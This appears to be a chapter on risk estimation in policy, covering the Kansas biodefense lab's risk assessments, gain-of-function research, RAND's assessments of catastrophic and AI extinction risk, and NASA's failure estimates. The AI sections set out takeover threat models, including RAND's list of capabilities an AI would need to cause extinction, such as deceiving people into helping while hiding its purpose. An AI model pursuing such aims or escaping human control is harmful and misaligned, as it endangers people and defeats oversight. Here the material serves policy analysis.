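DHS published its revised assessment in February 2012, and a new committee reviewed it in the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012).

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50 years | Nearly 70% | 0.11% |
| Chance per year | About 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Outcome | A release that causes infection outside | An accidental release, whether or not it infects anything |
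| Who worked out the total | The reviewers, from DHS's estimates | DHS |
| Share of design work complete | 15% | 65% |
| Likeliest cause | Human error | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

The 50-year figures differ by a factor of about 640 and the yearly ones by about 1,100. The 50-year factor is smaller because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a high yearly risk adds less to the total each year.

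The outcomes also differ, since the 2010 estimate was the chance of an infection and the 2012 estimate was the chance of a release. Some releases infect nothing, so the 2012 figure for infections would have been below 0.11 per cent, and the drop was larger than it looks.

Even the scope of the 70 per cent figure is unclear. The 2010 committee described adding the risks across all escape routes, but the 2012 committee attributed the figure to the two riskiest scenarios, contaminated objects and workers without respiratory protection. The 2012 estimate covers 142 events, including natural disasters.

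News reports dropped most of these distinctions. An Associated Press story, which Kansas Public Radio ran under the title *Latest Assessment DHS Reduces Risk Factor NBAF*, reported that the chance of release had fallen from 70 per cent to 0.1 per cent and that supporters credited changes to the design.

### Better walls and better assumptions

The National Academies' *Evaluation of Design Plans and Personnel Preparedness* records that reviewers in 2010 were alarmed that the animal rooms lacked a second, parallel bank of exhaust filters, and that the reasons seemed to be cost and practicality. By 2012 the designers had improved the design, addressing the 2010 reviewers' concerns and strengthening part of the building to withstand winds of 228 miles an hour.

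The reviewers accepted that a better design might explain some of the fall, but they found no evidence that DHS had consistently included the new design in its calculations. The tornado estimate, for instance, did not properly reflect the strengthened structure. Much of the fall seemed to come from what DHS assumed about people and viruses.

Workers without respiratory protection had accounted for about half of the 70 per cent estimate, so DHS now assumed that everyone handling infected animals would always wear a respirator. It put the respirators' failure rate at 2.5 per cent, citing a study of respirator use in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. The National Research Council pointed out that the failure rate in that study was about 75 per cent. DHS also had laboratory data on respirators, but those tests did not account for head movement or differences in face shape.

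The same passage gives a reason to think the 2010 figure was too high. Foot-and-mouth laboratories around the world did not require respirators, and experiments with a couple of strains had found that showering and changing clothes were enough to stop workers carrying the virus to other animals. If that holds generally, the scenario behind half of the 70 per cent was largely unrealistic. Removing it would leave 35 per cent if one halves the total risk, or about 45 per cent if one halves the yearly risk. Both are still hundreds of times the 2012 figure.

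DHS also assumed that a spill would contain much less virus than the reviewers expected. For growing virus in cell cultures, the most common daily procedure, the reviewers thought DHS's concentration was at least 100 times too low. DHS had relied on a 1966 paper about which cells were best for detecting the virus, although laboratories had since switched to other cells.

In 2010 both DHS and its reviewers considered human error the most likely cause of an escape. In 2012 DHS estimated that natural disasters were about 20 times more likely to cause a release than all the errors and failures in the laboratory's ordinary work. Given its total estimate of 1 in 46,000 a year, this implies that ordinary work would release the virus about once in a million years. Five years before that estimate, an escape from a laboratory had caused an outbreak in Britain. For at least one escape route, DHS assumed,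 with little justification, that its staff would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled people in similar laboratories.

By contrast, the reviewers thought DHS had overestimated the risk from natural disasters. It had based its earthquake estimate on slow ground shaking, which has little effect on a low building, and this made a damaging earthquake look perhaps 20 times too likely. Ron Trewyn, Kansas State University's vice president for research, concluded that the true total was probably below 0.11 per cent and told KCUR, a Kansas City radio station, that critics were "quibbling over small numbers".

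His conclusion depends on the estimate for ordinary work. If natural disasters posed no risk, the 50-year total would drop to about 0.005 per cent, but it would return to 0.11 per cent if DHS had underestimated the risk from ordinary work by a factor of 21. The reviewers had found individual inputs that were too low by factors of 10 or 100. Because DHS multiplied such inputs together, two that were each five times too low would be enough to produce an error of that size.

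### Three safeguards on a bad day

DHS also treated all events as independent of one another. Many engineering risk assessments do this to reduce complexity, according to *Managing Risk Assessment Stakeholder Engagement Processes* (Leveridge, 2014), a dissertation that includes the Kansas laboratory among its cases. Assuming independence can make a risk look far too small, as with the reactor study's backup water supply.

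Suppose a worker can carry the virus out only if three safeguards fail on the same day: a mask, a shower and a rule against going near livestock. Each fails on about 1 day in 100. If the failures are independent, all three safeguards fail on the same day with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 day in a million.

Now suppose the failures cluster. On 1 day in 100, the laboratory is short-staffed and rushed, and each safeguard has a 1 in 2 chance of failing. On other days, each has a 1 in 200 chance of failing.

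| Type of day | Share of days | Each safeguard fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.5% | 1 in 8 million |
| Bad | 1% | 50% | 1 in 8 |
| All days | 100% | About 1% | About 1 in 800 |

Each safeguard is about as reliable as before, but all three now fail together about 1,250 times as often. Nearly all the risk comes from the bad days. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would make the first answer 100 times smaller but only halve the second.

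As an example, Greg Baecher, the engineer who chaired the 2012 committee, said in KCUR's *NBAF's Real Risk Still Anyone's Guess* that laboratory technicians are likely to make more mistakes during an earthquake, which DHS had not allowed for.

A safeguard can also work at one step without removing the danger at the next. *Supporting information event tree details and probabilities* (2024), a supplement to a laboratory accident model by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, gives the example of a worker whose gloves do not tear. The virus is still on the outside of the gloves, and the worker can pick it up when taking them off. At that point, therefore, intact gloves do not reduce the model's figure for the amount of virus that could escape.

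The National Research Council concluded that ignoring such connections could have led DHS to seriously underestimate the total and rank the causes wrongly. This is a worse problem than the reactor study had, because that study's ranking of dangers was still useful when its total was in doubt. In Kansas, a manager who trusted the 2012 ranking would have given earthquakes priority over staff training.

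The reviewers' task was to judge the assessment, and they did not produce a corrected figure. In many places they could not reproduce DHS's results. Baecher told KCUR that the committee did not consider any of the numbers "trustable as the basis for judging risk".

### A condition that a bad review could satisfy

Congress had frozen the construction money before anyone calculated the 70 per cent figure, but the figure probably prolonged the delay. In 2011 Congress blocked the money again until DHS had finished half of the design and submitted a revised assessment. The law, which the National Research Council reprints, required DHS to calculate the overall risk over 50 years and explain how to "significantly reduce risks". The 2010 review had found so many other faults that Congress might have demanded a revision anyway, but the demand for a 50-year total closely matches the reviewers' complaint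 that DHS had not supplied one.

The second review, also critical, called the new assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects" and too weak a basis for judging the risk. But the law required DHS to submit an assessment and have it reviewed, and did not require the reviewers to approve it. Kansas governor Sam Brownback and the state's two senators said that the review met Congress's requirements and that construction should begin. A letter from lawmakers, quoted in Agri-Pulse's *Kansas lawmakers urge construction of bio defense facility*, presented the laboratory as a matter of national security.

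The Department of Homeland Security wrote on its website that it would address the reviewers' questions as it continued to assess risk. It also emphasised the reviewers' finding that the design was sound, but the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning* warned readers not to take its comments as an evaluation of the building's safety.

DHS then cited tight budgets and asked for another study, this time of whether the country needed such a laboratory. The choice of Kansas was not open to review. Construction eventually went ahead, and GAO (2020) shows the building site in November 2019.

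The low figure probably had little authority. Decision-makers knew that the reviewers had rejected it. The project survived because its supporters had other arguments. Plum Island was wearing out, almost everyone agreed that the country needed a replacement, and New York's members of Congress would not accept a laboratory there for the most dangerous pathogens. A believable estimate of 20 per cent might have changed the decision, but nobody produced one.

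The assessments had a clearer effect on the building. Engineers could act on the reviewers' complaint about missing filters without knowing the total risk, as they could with the reactor valves.

### Gain-of-function research and relative risk

In October 2014 the US government took a different approach to gain-of-function research by pausing new funding for such experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. In this research, scientists alter a virus in ways that may make it more dangerous, for example to learn how it could start a pandemic.

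Scientists were already disputing the absolute risk. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, used records of infections among American laboratory workers to estimate a rate of about one infection for every 500 years of a laboratory's operation. They multiplied this rate by a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infection with a highly transmissible flu virus would spread widely. This gave a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 that a laboratory doing the work would cause a pandemic in a given year.

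Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, replied that these records did not represent his laboratory, which had extra safeguards such as vaccinated staff. Allowing for these safeguards, he calculated that an infection from his work would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. As in Kansas, the estimate depended heavily on how effective the analyst assumed each safeguard to be.

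The National Institutes of Health commissioned Gryphon Scientific to analyse the risks and benefits. Gryphon found too little data on laboratory accidents and human error to support absolute rates, so it mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones. Such a comparison can work without an accident rate. For example, if an escaped natural strain has a 5 per cent chance of causing a pandemic and an altered strain has a 10 per cent chance, the altered strain is twice as dangerous to work with, provided accidents are equally common with both.

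Such a ratio can show which experiments deserve the most caution, but not whether the risk is acceptable, since twice a negligible risk may still be negligible. Officials settled the policy without an agreed absolute figure. In 2016 the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended extra oversight for a small subset of the experiments. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began requiring expert review before it funded research likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens. The review panel had to judge whether the benefits justified the risks, under rules that set no maximum probability.

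## The federal risk assessment that gave no probability for AI

Officials settled the gain-of-function dispute without a figure that everyone accepted. Congress had already passed a law requiring figures for a wider set of dangers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022 required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess threats that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" or cause human extinction.

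### What Congress asked for

The law, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to send Congress "expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk" for the next 30 years. DHS also had to estimate the likelihood of each of the most worrying threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible", an exception that did not apply to the combined estimate. The law required DHS to explain anything that limited its ability to assess the risk.

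The law's examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies", but the list does not mention AI by name.

DHS and FEMA gave the work to RAND, a research organisation that runs a federally funded centre for the department. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), reviewed published research on six hazards, including AI. (The Narayanan cited here is Anu Narayanan of RAND, not the Princeton computer scientist who argues against AI probabilities.) RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the report on 31 October 2024, ten months after the law's deadline for informing Congress.

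Among the tasks it took from the law, RAND lists the estimates for each threat, where "feasible and credible", but not the combined 30-year estimate. RAND's summary gives no combined figure either.

The report carries a notice that its results do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion. Two weeks after the report's release, Pielke (2024) described it in *Global Existential Risks* as an assessment that DHS had published. Readers could easily attribute RAND's decision not to give a probability for AI to the government.

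### What each hazard received

RAND's summary treats likelihood differently from one hazard to the next.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Traces of past impacts; observations of objects near Earth |
| Supereruption | 6.7 in 100,000 a year, or once in about 15,000 years | Clear but incomplete geological record |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% | Good near-term predictions, weaker for later decades |
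| Nuclear war this century | "Negligible to greater than 80%" | Direct effects well understood |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Over the 30-year period set by the law, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.2 per cent and the chance of an asteroid impact is about 3 in a million. Both figures are for the physical event, which people might survive, as they did the last known supereruption, at Taupō in New Zealand 26,000 years ago. Willis and colleagues had low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe leads to the collapse of civilisation, so even the best-supported numbers in the table do not measure the risk of collapse.

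An AI catastrophe has no defined starting event equivalent to a volcanic eruption, so people would have to agree on what counts as the start before they could estimate how often one begins.

### RAND's reasons

A section headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities" gives two main reasons. One is that the evidence is too thin, because AI is entirely new, supereruptions are very rare, and scientists do not understand extreme climate change well. RAND considered structured elicitation, in which analysts collect probabilities from experts by a set procedure, but thought it would probably be inadequate for very new risks. RAND expected to have low confidence in probabilities for such risks "derived from any source for the foreseeable future".

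Congress had asked for expert estimates, so it was presumably willing to accept informed opinion. But the words "feasible and credible" left RAND free to decide that opinion was not good enough. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* proposes a version of the method engineers used on reactors. The researchers criticize current AI assessments for often relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. Their method could expose those assumptions, but it would not supply the missing failure records.

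RAND's other reason is that people use probabilities to compare risks, and these six arise in such different ways that a comparison "would submerge more information than it would reveal". For example, the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 1.1 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2050, which is more than five times a 0.2 per cent chance of a supereruption. But the AI figure is based on opinion and covers only the death of nearly everyone, while the eruption figure is based on geology and covers any supereruption, however many people it kills.

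In its chapter on AI, RAND describes AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". To calculate how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war, an analyst would need the probability of nuclear war with AI and without it, and RAND thinks nobody has a credible figure for either.

The chapter also uses a formal definition of deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the future will unfold, the probabilities to use in that model, or how to value the possible outcomes. AI arguably meets all three.

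### Likelihood in words

RAND described the likelihood of an AI catastrophe in words rather than numbers. It called the chance of an AI takeover over a period such as 100 years "unknowable", and wrote that there was "no compelling evidence" that one could happen in the next 30 years. It described such scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". It judged AI about as likely as humans to cause a global environmental catastrophe, a likelihood it said "seems high as it is".

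Evidence too weak to support a numerical probability is also too weak to show that the probability is low, though many readers will understand "no compelling evidence" to mean that it is. RAND held numerical estimates to a stricter standard than its own verbal ones, which are harder to score for accuracy later. The verbal estimates also rest on a literature search that ended in September 2023.

RAND was also inconsistent about the trend. A table in its final chapter lists the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, while the summary says the uncertainty is too large to determine the change with any confidence.

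### Why nuclear war got a range

The evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war is hardly better than it is for AI catastrophe. Willis and colleagues quote a National Academies study that found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, and they write in their AI chapter that no credible probability distribution exists for global nuclear war. But they still give a range for nuclear war in the summary and a table of published estimates in the nuclear chapter.

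The high end of the range probably reflects an estimate by Martin Hellman, a mathematician who used probabilistic risk assessment to put the chance of nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year. In RAND's table, this becomes about 54 per cent by 2100. Hellman's uncertainty range was 0.3 to 3 per cent a year, or roughly 21 to 90 per cent over the same 77 years or so.

RAND's nuclear table also includes eight medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament. The same tournament had produced figures for AI.

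| Median forecast for 2100 | Nuclear war (printed by RAND) | AI (not printed) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 4% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, experts in the subject | 8% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, experts in the subject | 0.55% | 3% |

Near its end, the AI chapter does give the researcher survey's median estimate of 5 per cent in 2016 and 2022, and a median of 2 per cent from a similar survey in 2019. It also reports a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2050 from a study with 80 participants, apparently the tournament's experts. The chapter omits the superforecasters' lower estimates, and the summary includes none of these figures.

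One defence of the difference is that nuclear war is a much clearer event. People may disagree about its probability, but they will know if it happens, and scientists have studied the effects of the weapons since 1945. That justifies more confidence about the consequences of nuclear war, but it does not make estimates of its likelihood more credible.

The nuclear range summarizes other people's estimates without endorsing any of them, whereas "deeply uncertain" is RAND's own judgment about AI. RAND could have reported outside estimates and its own judgment for both hazards. Different authors wrote the two chapters, which may explain the difference more than any rule about when to publish a number does.

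The assessment might have given a range for AI, such as "from well under 1 per cent to more than 10 per cent, depending on whom one asks and about what". This would have been little help in setting a budget, but Congress would have learned from it that informed people disagree widely and that many do not consider the risk negligible. However, busy readers might have remembered only one end of the range.

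Lohn describes a way to publish an estimate together with a judgement of its quality. Suppose an expert gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and an 80 per cent chance of none, and an analyst considers the expert 30 per cent reliable. Multiplying both figures by 0.3 gives 6 per cent for catastrophe and 24 per cent against it, and the remaining 70 per cent is assigned to ignorance. Readers could then see how little support the original 20 per cent had, although the analyst would still have to justify the 30 per cent.

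### Choosing without a probability

RAND organised each assessment around a storyline covering how the danger could arise, what it would do, where people could intervene and how good the evidence is. It then recommended decision-making under deep uncertainty, a group of methods for choosing a policy when nobody trusts the forecast. Robert Lempert, who co-wrote the report, also co-wrote the definition of deep uncertainty it uses.

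In these methods, an analyst describes many plausible futures, tests each policy in all of them and looks for those where it fails badly. The analyst then changes the policy or plans how to adjust it as new information arrives. The aim is a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any.

Here is an invented example with two futures. The numbers are costs to society, including benefits it misses.

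| Policy | AI stays under control | AI escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 1,000 |
| Monitoring, with power to withdraw systems | 10 | 500 |
| Halt to development | 500 | 100 |

One common measure is regret, the difference between a policy's cost and the lowest cost available in the same future. The worst regret is 900 (1,000 − 100) with no new rules, 500 with a halt, and 400 with monitoring. An official who wants to minimize the worst regret can choose monitoring without using any probability.

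In the same table, monitoring has the lowest average cost if the chance of losing control is between about 2 and 55 per cent, so a probability would change that choice only if it fell outside this range. Two officials who put the chance at 5 and 25 per cent can therefore support the same policy, but one who accepts a figure as low as the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would prefer no new rules.

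The method still depends on judgement. If a halt cost 300 instead of 500 in the future where AI stays under control, its worst regret would fall to 300 and it would rank above monitoring. People who disagree about AI also disagree about such costs. The result also depends heavily on which futures the analyst includes, because each one counts fully, however improbable, and omitted futures don't count at all.

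RAND recommended testing how measures would perform in different futures, but it did not do this for AI. It listed possible measures, including human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring after release, the ability to withdraw a system, and a pause until safety protocols exist.

### RAND's 2025 study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which also avoided probabilities. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team knew that forecasters often put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, but doubted that such predictions were useful for policymaking. The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it by examining three possible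 routes to extinction.

- Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, people are too numerous and too spread out, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.
- Disease was a plausible route. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
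- Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could leave none.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get people to help it while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep operating without people. Vermeer thought someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps by accident.

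Unlike a single percentage, this analysis shows officials where to intervene. Governments can restrict the strongest greenhouse gases and watch for new diseases whether or not AI is ever the cause. But the study covered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and it left out disasters that people survive, so nobody can derive a probability of catastrophe from it.

Journalists supplied a likelihood anyway. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* said in its headline that AI "probably won't kill us all" and told readers that Vermeer considered extinction "highly unlikely". The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported that AI was "currently unlikely" to wipe out humanity on its own. In his own article, Vermeer calls extinction "very hard" for an AI to bring about, which is a claim about difficulty. The likelihood also depends on how capable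 AI becomes, which the team did not forecast.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* criticizes the study on this point. It argues that an AI that had already taken control could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. Isolated survivors would be much less of an obstacle to such an AI because it would have unlimited time. On this view, the important question is whether people lose control in the first place, which the study did not address.

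### Other official reports

Two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs with the backing of about 30 countries, also give no probability for an AI catastrophe. The first full edition, published in January 2025, reports that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. The February 2026 edition again describes a range of opinion.

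Britain's 2023 National Risk Register put the chance of a pandemic within five years at 5 to 25 per cent. But the register scores worst-case scenarios for particular events, and the government had not written one for AI. The register listed AI among "chronic" risks, long-running pressures that can make sudden emergencies worse, and it did not score these risks. RAND had likewise described AI mainly as an amplifier of other risks. This approach suits disinformation or job losses better than a sudden loss of control, for which officials could write a scenario.

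### What the missing number changed

RAND based its recommendations more on the quality of the evidence than on any probability. For well-understood hazards of limited reach, such as small asteroids and stronger storms, Willis and colleagues advised governments to develop and test plans. For AI, they recommended research, international dialogue, and scenario-based exercises.

The assessment also marked recovery from an AI catastrophe "not applicable" because there were too many undefined ways one could happen. This is hard to reconcile with its advice to plan for many possible futures under uncertainty. In case of nuclear war, it recommended stores of food and medicine and arrangements to keep government running, which would also help if AI had helped to start the war. An emergency planner who looked up AI in the report would find nothing to prepare. A probability would not have solved this,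 because a planner needs to know what might happen more than how likely it is.

There is little sign that AI lost political attention to hazards with better probability estimates. A supereruption has the most exact yearly probability in the summary, but RAND knew of no credible way to prevent one. By September 2026, members of Congress were proposing bans, kill switches and a select committee for AI.

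It is also difficult to trace any AI policy to the report. Its recommendations were broad, and others had made similar ones. An executive order of October 2023 had already required DHS and other agencies to assess the dangers of AI to critical infrastructure, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 for political reasons unrelated to RAND's evidence ratings. In January 2026 Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu met experts from RAND and elsewhere to discuss "no-regrets" actions on AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). The phrase fits RAND's approach, but the idea is much older than the report.

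Personal estimates circulated in the absence of an official one. Schumer had asked for them in December 2023, before RAND published anything, so the demand for them did not come from the lack of a number in the federal assessment. When Sanders wanted a figure in April 2026, he quoted Hinton's, as the assessment's summary gave no figure. Even an official range might not have displaced personal estimates, since campaigners passed over the tournament's lower medians.

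RAND has since moved towards questions that experts may be better able to answer. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 experts to find the most promising ways to reduce the probability of a catastrophe. Experts can judge such measures without agreeing on the total risk, as they can with changes to a nuclear plant. Both members of the 2024 report's nuclear team also co-wrote *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which borrows three indicators from mathematical models of animal populations and ecosystems.

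RAND's tone has also changed. In September 2026 it published advice on American strategy for superintelligence. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* introduces the paper by noting that a growing number of experts believe superintelligence is possible. Two years earlier, RAND had treated the dangers of such systems as a philosophical exercise. It had never given a probability, so nobody can say how much its view has changed.

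The law requires a new assessment only every ten years, so the next is due in December 2033. Kokotajlo sees an even chance that AI companies will have automated their own research at least five years before then.

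## NASA's decision to stop calculating failure probabilities

RAND gave no probability for an AI catastrophe because it thought the evidence too weak. NASA, the US space agency, knew far more about its rockets than RAND did about AI, and in the 1960s it calculated the chance that a mission would fail. It then largely gave up such calculations, reportedly because the answers were discouraging, and relied mainly on lists of parts whose failure could be fatal. Yet by January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke up just after launch, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers were putting the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight.

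### The Moon landing estimate

The usual story is that the contractor General Electric calculated a less than 5 per cent chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. NASA engineer Harry Jones retells it second-hand in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, without naming the company. In his version, the head of NASA felt that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work.

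NASA's own handbook, the *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for NASA Managers and Practitioners* (Stamatelatos, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2002), is more cautious. It begins the story with "Legend has it" and says only that the result was very low. Jones also repeats a claim that 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely. That is ten lost crews for every successful one, or a success rate of about 9 per cent, so the recollections don't quite agree.

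NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) gives much milder figures. The goals for the Moon landing were a 90 per cent chance of mission success and a 99.9 per cent chance that the crew would survive. Each rocket stage and spacecraft also had its own reliability target. When NASA combined the targets its centres and contractors were working to, it got 73 per cent for mission success and 96 per cent for crew survival. These were targets, not predictions, and they left out ground equipment. NASA planned to publish its first predictions for the landing in the next quarterly report.

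NASA was still calculating failure probabilities in mid-1965, and its figures were much worse than its goals. The evidence for the 5 per cent estimate and the order to stop comes from later accounts. The 1965 report also lists single failures that could end a mission, so when NASA turned to such lists, it seems to have mainly dropped the overall probabilities rather than adopted a new method.

If somebody did calculate 5 per cent, the figure was far too low for the missions that flew. Six of the seven attempted landings succeeded, and all seven crews came home. The probability of at least six successes would have been about 1 in 10 million if each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, and about 40 per cent if each had a 73 per cent chance.

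Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, blame excessive caution for the pessimism of the Apollo estimates. To be safe, analysts gave each subsystem a deliberately high failure rate, and the overestimates compounded when the rates were combined. If a mission needs 50 parts to work and each fails once in 1,000 missions, the chance of success is 95 per cent. If an analyst makes every failure rate ten times higher, the chance of success drops to 61 per cent. NASA's managers could see that such results were wrong, and they lost faith in the method as well as the inputs.

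Another possibility, suggested by Jones's account, is that an estimate could be reasonable for an early design but wrong by the time the astronauts flew. He credits Apollo's success to an early awareness of danger, which made its engineers unusually careful.

### What a list of critical parts leaves out

NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis. In this method, an engineer takes one part at a time, asks how it could fail, and works out the worst effect on the crew, the vehicle and the mission. According to NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966), the aim was to find the items that contributed most to unreliability and to crew safety problems.

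On the shuttle, a part was "Criticality 1" if its failure alone could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and "1R" if it had a backup. Criticality 2 meant the mission could be lost. According to the National Academies, NASA had a policy against flying with critical items. Any that remained went on a Critical Items List with a written reason for keeping them, and managers had to grant a waiver before the shuttle could fly.

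This method is good for finding single weak points, and it often leads engineers to remove them. It is much less useful for comparing risks. Suppose a Criticality 1 valve fails once in a million flights, while two pumps, rated only 1R because they back each other up, each fail once in 50 flights. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail together once in 2,500 flights, which makes them 400 times as dangerous as the valve. A manager who went by the categories would still fix the valve first. The pumps would be even more dangerous if a single fault could disable both.

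The method's ground rules also exclude cases where several unrelated failures happen together, according to *Identification, Control and Management of Critical Items Lists*, a NASA practice note. Yet Stamatelatos and colleagues report that several fairly common, almost harmless events in combination are often more dangerous than one rare and terrible failure.

A list of critical items also doesn't give the total risk. The shuttle's list had 2,369 items before the Challenger accident. If 1,000 of them could each destroy the vehicle, the average item would have to cause a disaster only once in 100 million flights for the total risk to be 1 in 100,000. Officials who granted waivers one at a time did not have to consider whether such a low rate was believable.

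### One shuttle lost in 300 years

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, and wrote an appendix to its report. The appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. If the engineers were right, it would expect to lose one about every three months at that rate.

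The shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters to take off, and a safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought this rate was too high because it included the first flights of new designs. He suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets and perhaps slightly better than 1 in 100 with special care, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. With two boosters, the risk to each shuttle flight would be double the risk from one.

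NASA replied that those rockets had carried no people. In a 1985 safety analysis, it argued that the shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

NASA wrote that analysis because it planned to launch spacecraft powered by plutonium, which an accident could scatter, and such launches required a risk estimate. Jones reports that one study for Galileo, a probe to Jupiter, found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, but NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that analysts had disregarded data and assigned risk levels arbitrarily, apparently on the sponsor's instructions. NASA's Johnson Space Center used a booster failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

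Managers also put the chance of main engine failure at 1 in 100,000, the same figure as for the whole shuttle. These figures cannot all be right, because if the boosters and the engines each caused a disaster once in 100,000 flights, the shuttle would be lost at least twice in that many flights. Paté-Cornell and Dillon write that people at NASA casually quoted probabilities this small, for single systems or entire missions, to express confidence.

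The engineers also disagreed about how likely the main engines were to fail. Those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, while those at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The managers were still the most confident, as MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict for people who are committed to a technology but do not build it.

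NASA officials also brought numbers back in a less obvious form, as a "safety factor". Hot gas had been eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. Engineers do not design beams to crack, so a crack means that something is wrong, however much of the beam remains.

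NASA therefore still used probabilities after it stopped calculating them. People wanted to know how safe the shuttle was, and managers answered with a figure that had almost no basis. Unlike the 1975 reactor study, the figure came with no chain of estimates that critics could check.

Calculating the probability of failure might not have saved Challenger. *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* (Jones, 2018) calls the decision to abandon risk analysis the ultimate cause of the shuttle disasters, because it led to a dangerous design. The shuttle had no escape system for the crew, for example. But NASA also had to cut launch costs, and might have accepted the same design even if it had calculated a higher probability of failure. On the eve of the launch, engineers warned that the O-rings might not seal in the cold, and managers overruled them, a decision that didn't require an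 estimate of the total risk.

A few small studies before 1986 did estimate the risk of losing a shuttle, at about one loss in several thousand flights. The estimate was that low largely because NASA made the analysts use its own experts' opinions, including a 1 in 100,000 chance of a booster failure. With inputs this bad, calculating the risk could also give false reassurance.

The 1 in 100,000 figure probably had more influence on who flew. Feynman thought its worst effect was to encourage ordinary citizens to board the shuttle as if it were as safe as an airliner. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was one of the seven people who died on Challenger.

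### Were the data too thin?

NASA had a serious argument for avoiding probabilities. It flew each new machine only a few times, so it rarely had enough failures to estimate a failure rate. Bell and Esch (1989) reported in *The Space Shuttle* that even after Challenger, a lack of statistical data hampered NASA's experiments with probabilistic risk assessment. The record of older rockets was of limited use because engineers inspected the shuttle's boosters more carefully. Many people at NASA also thought that probabilities based partly on judgement were too subjective to trust.

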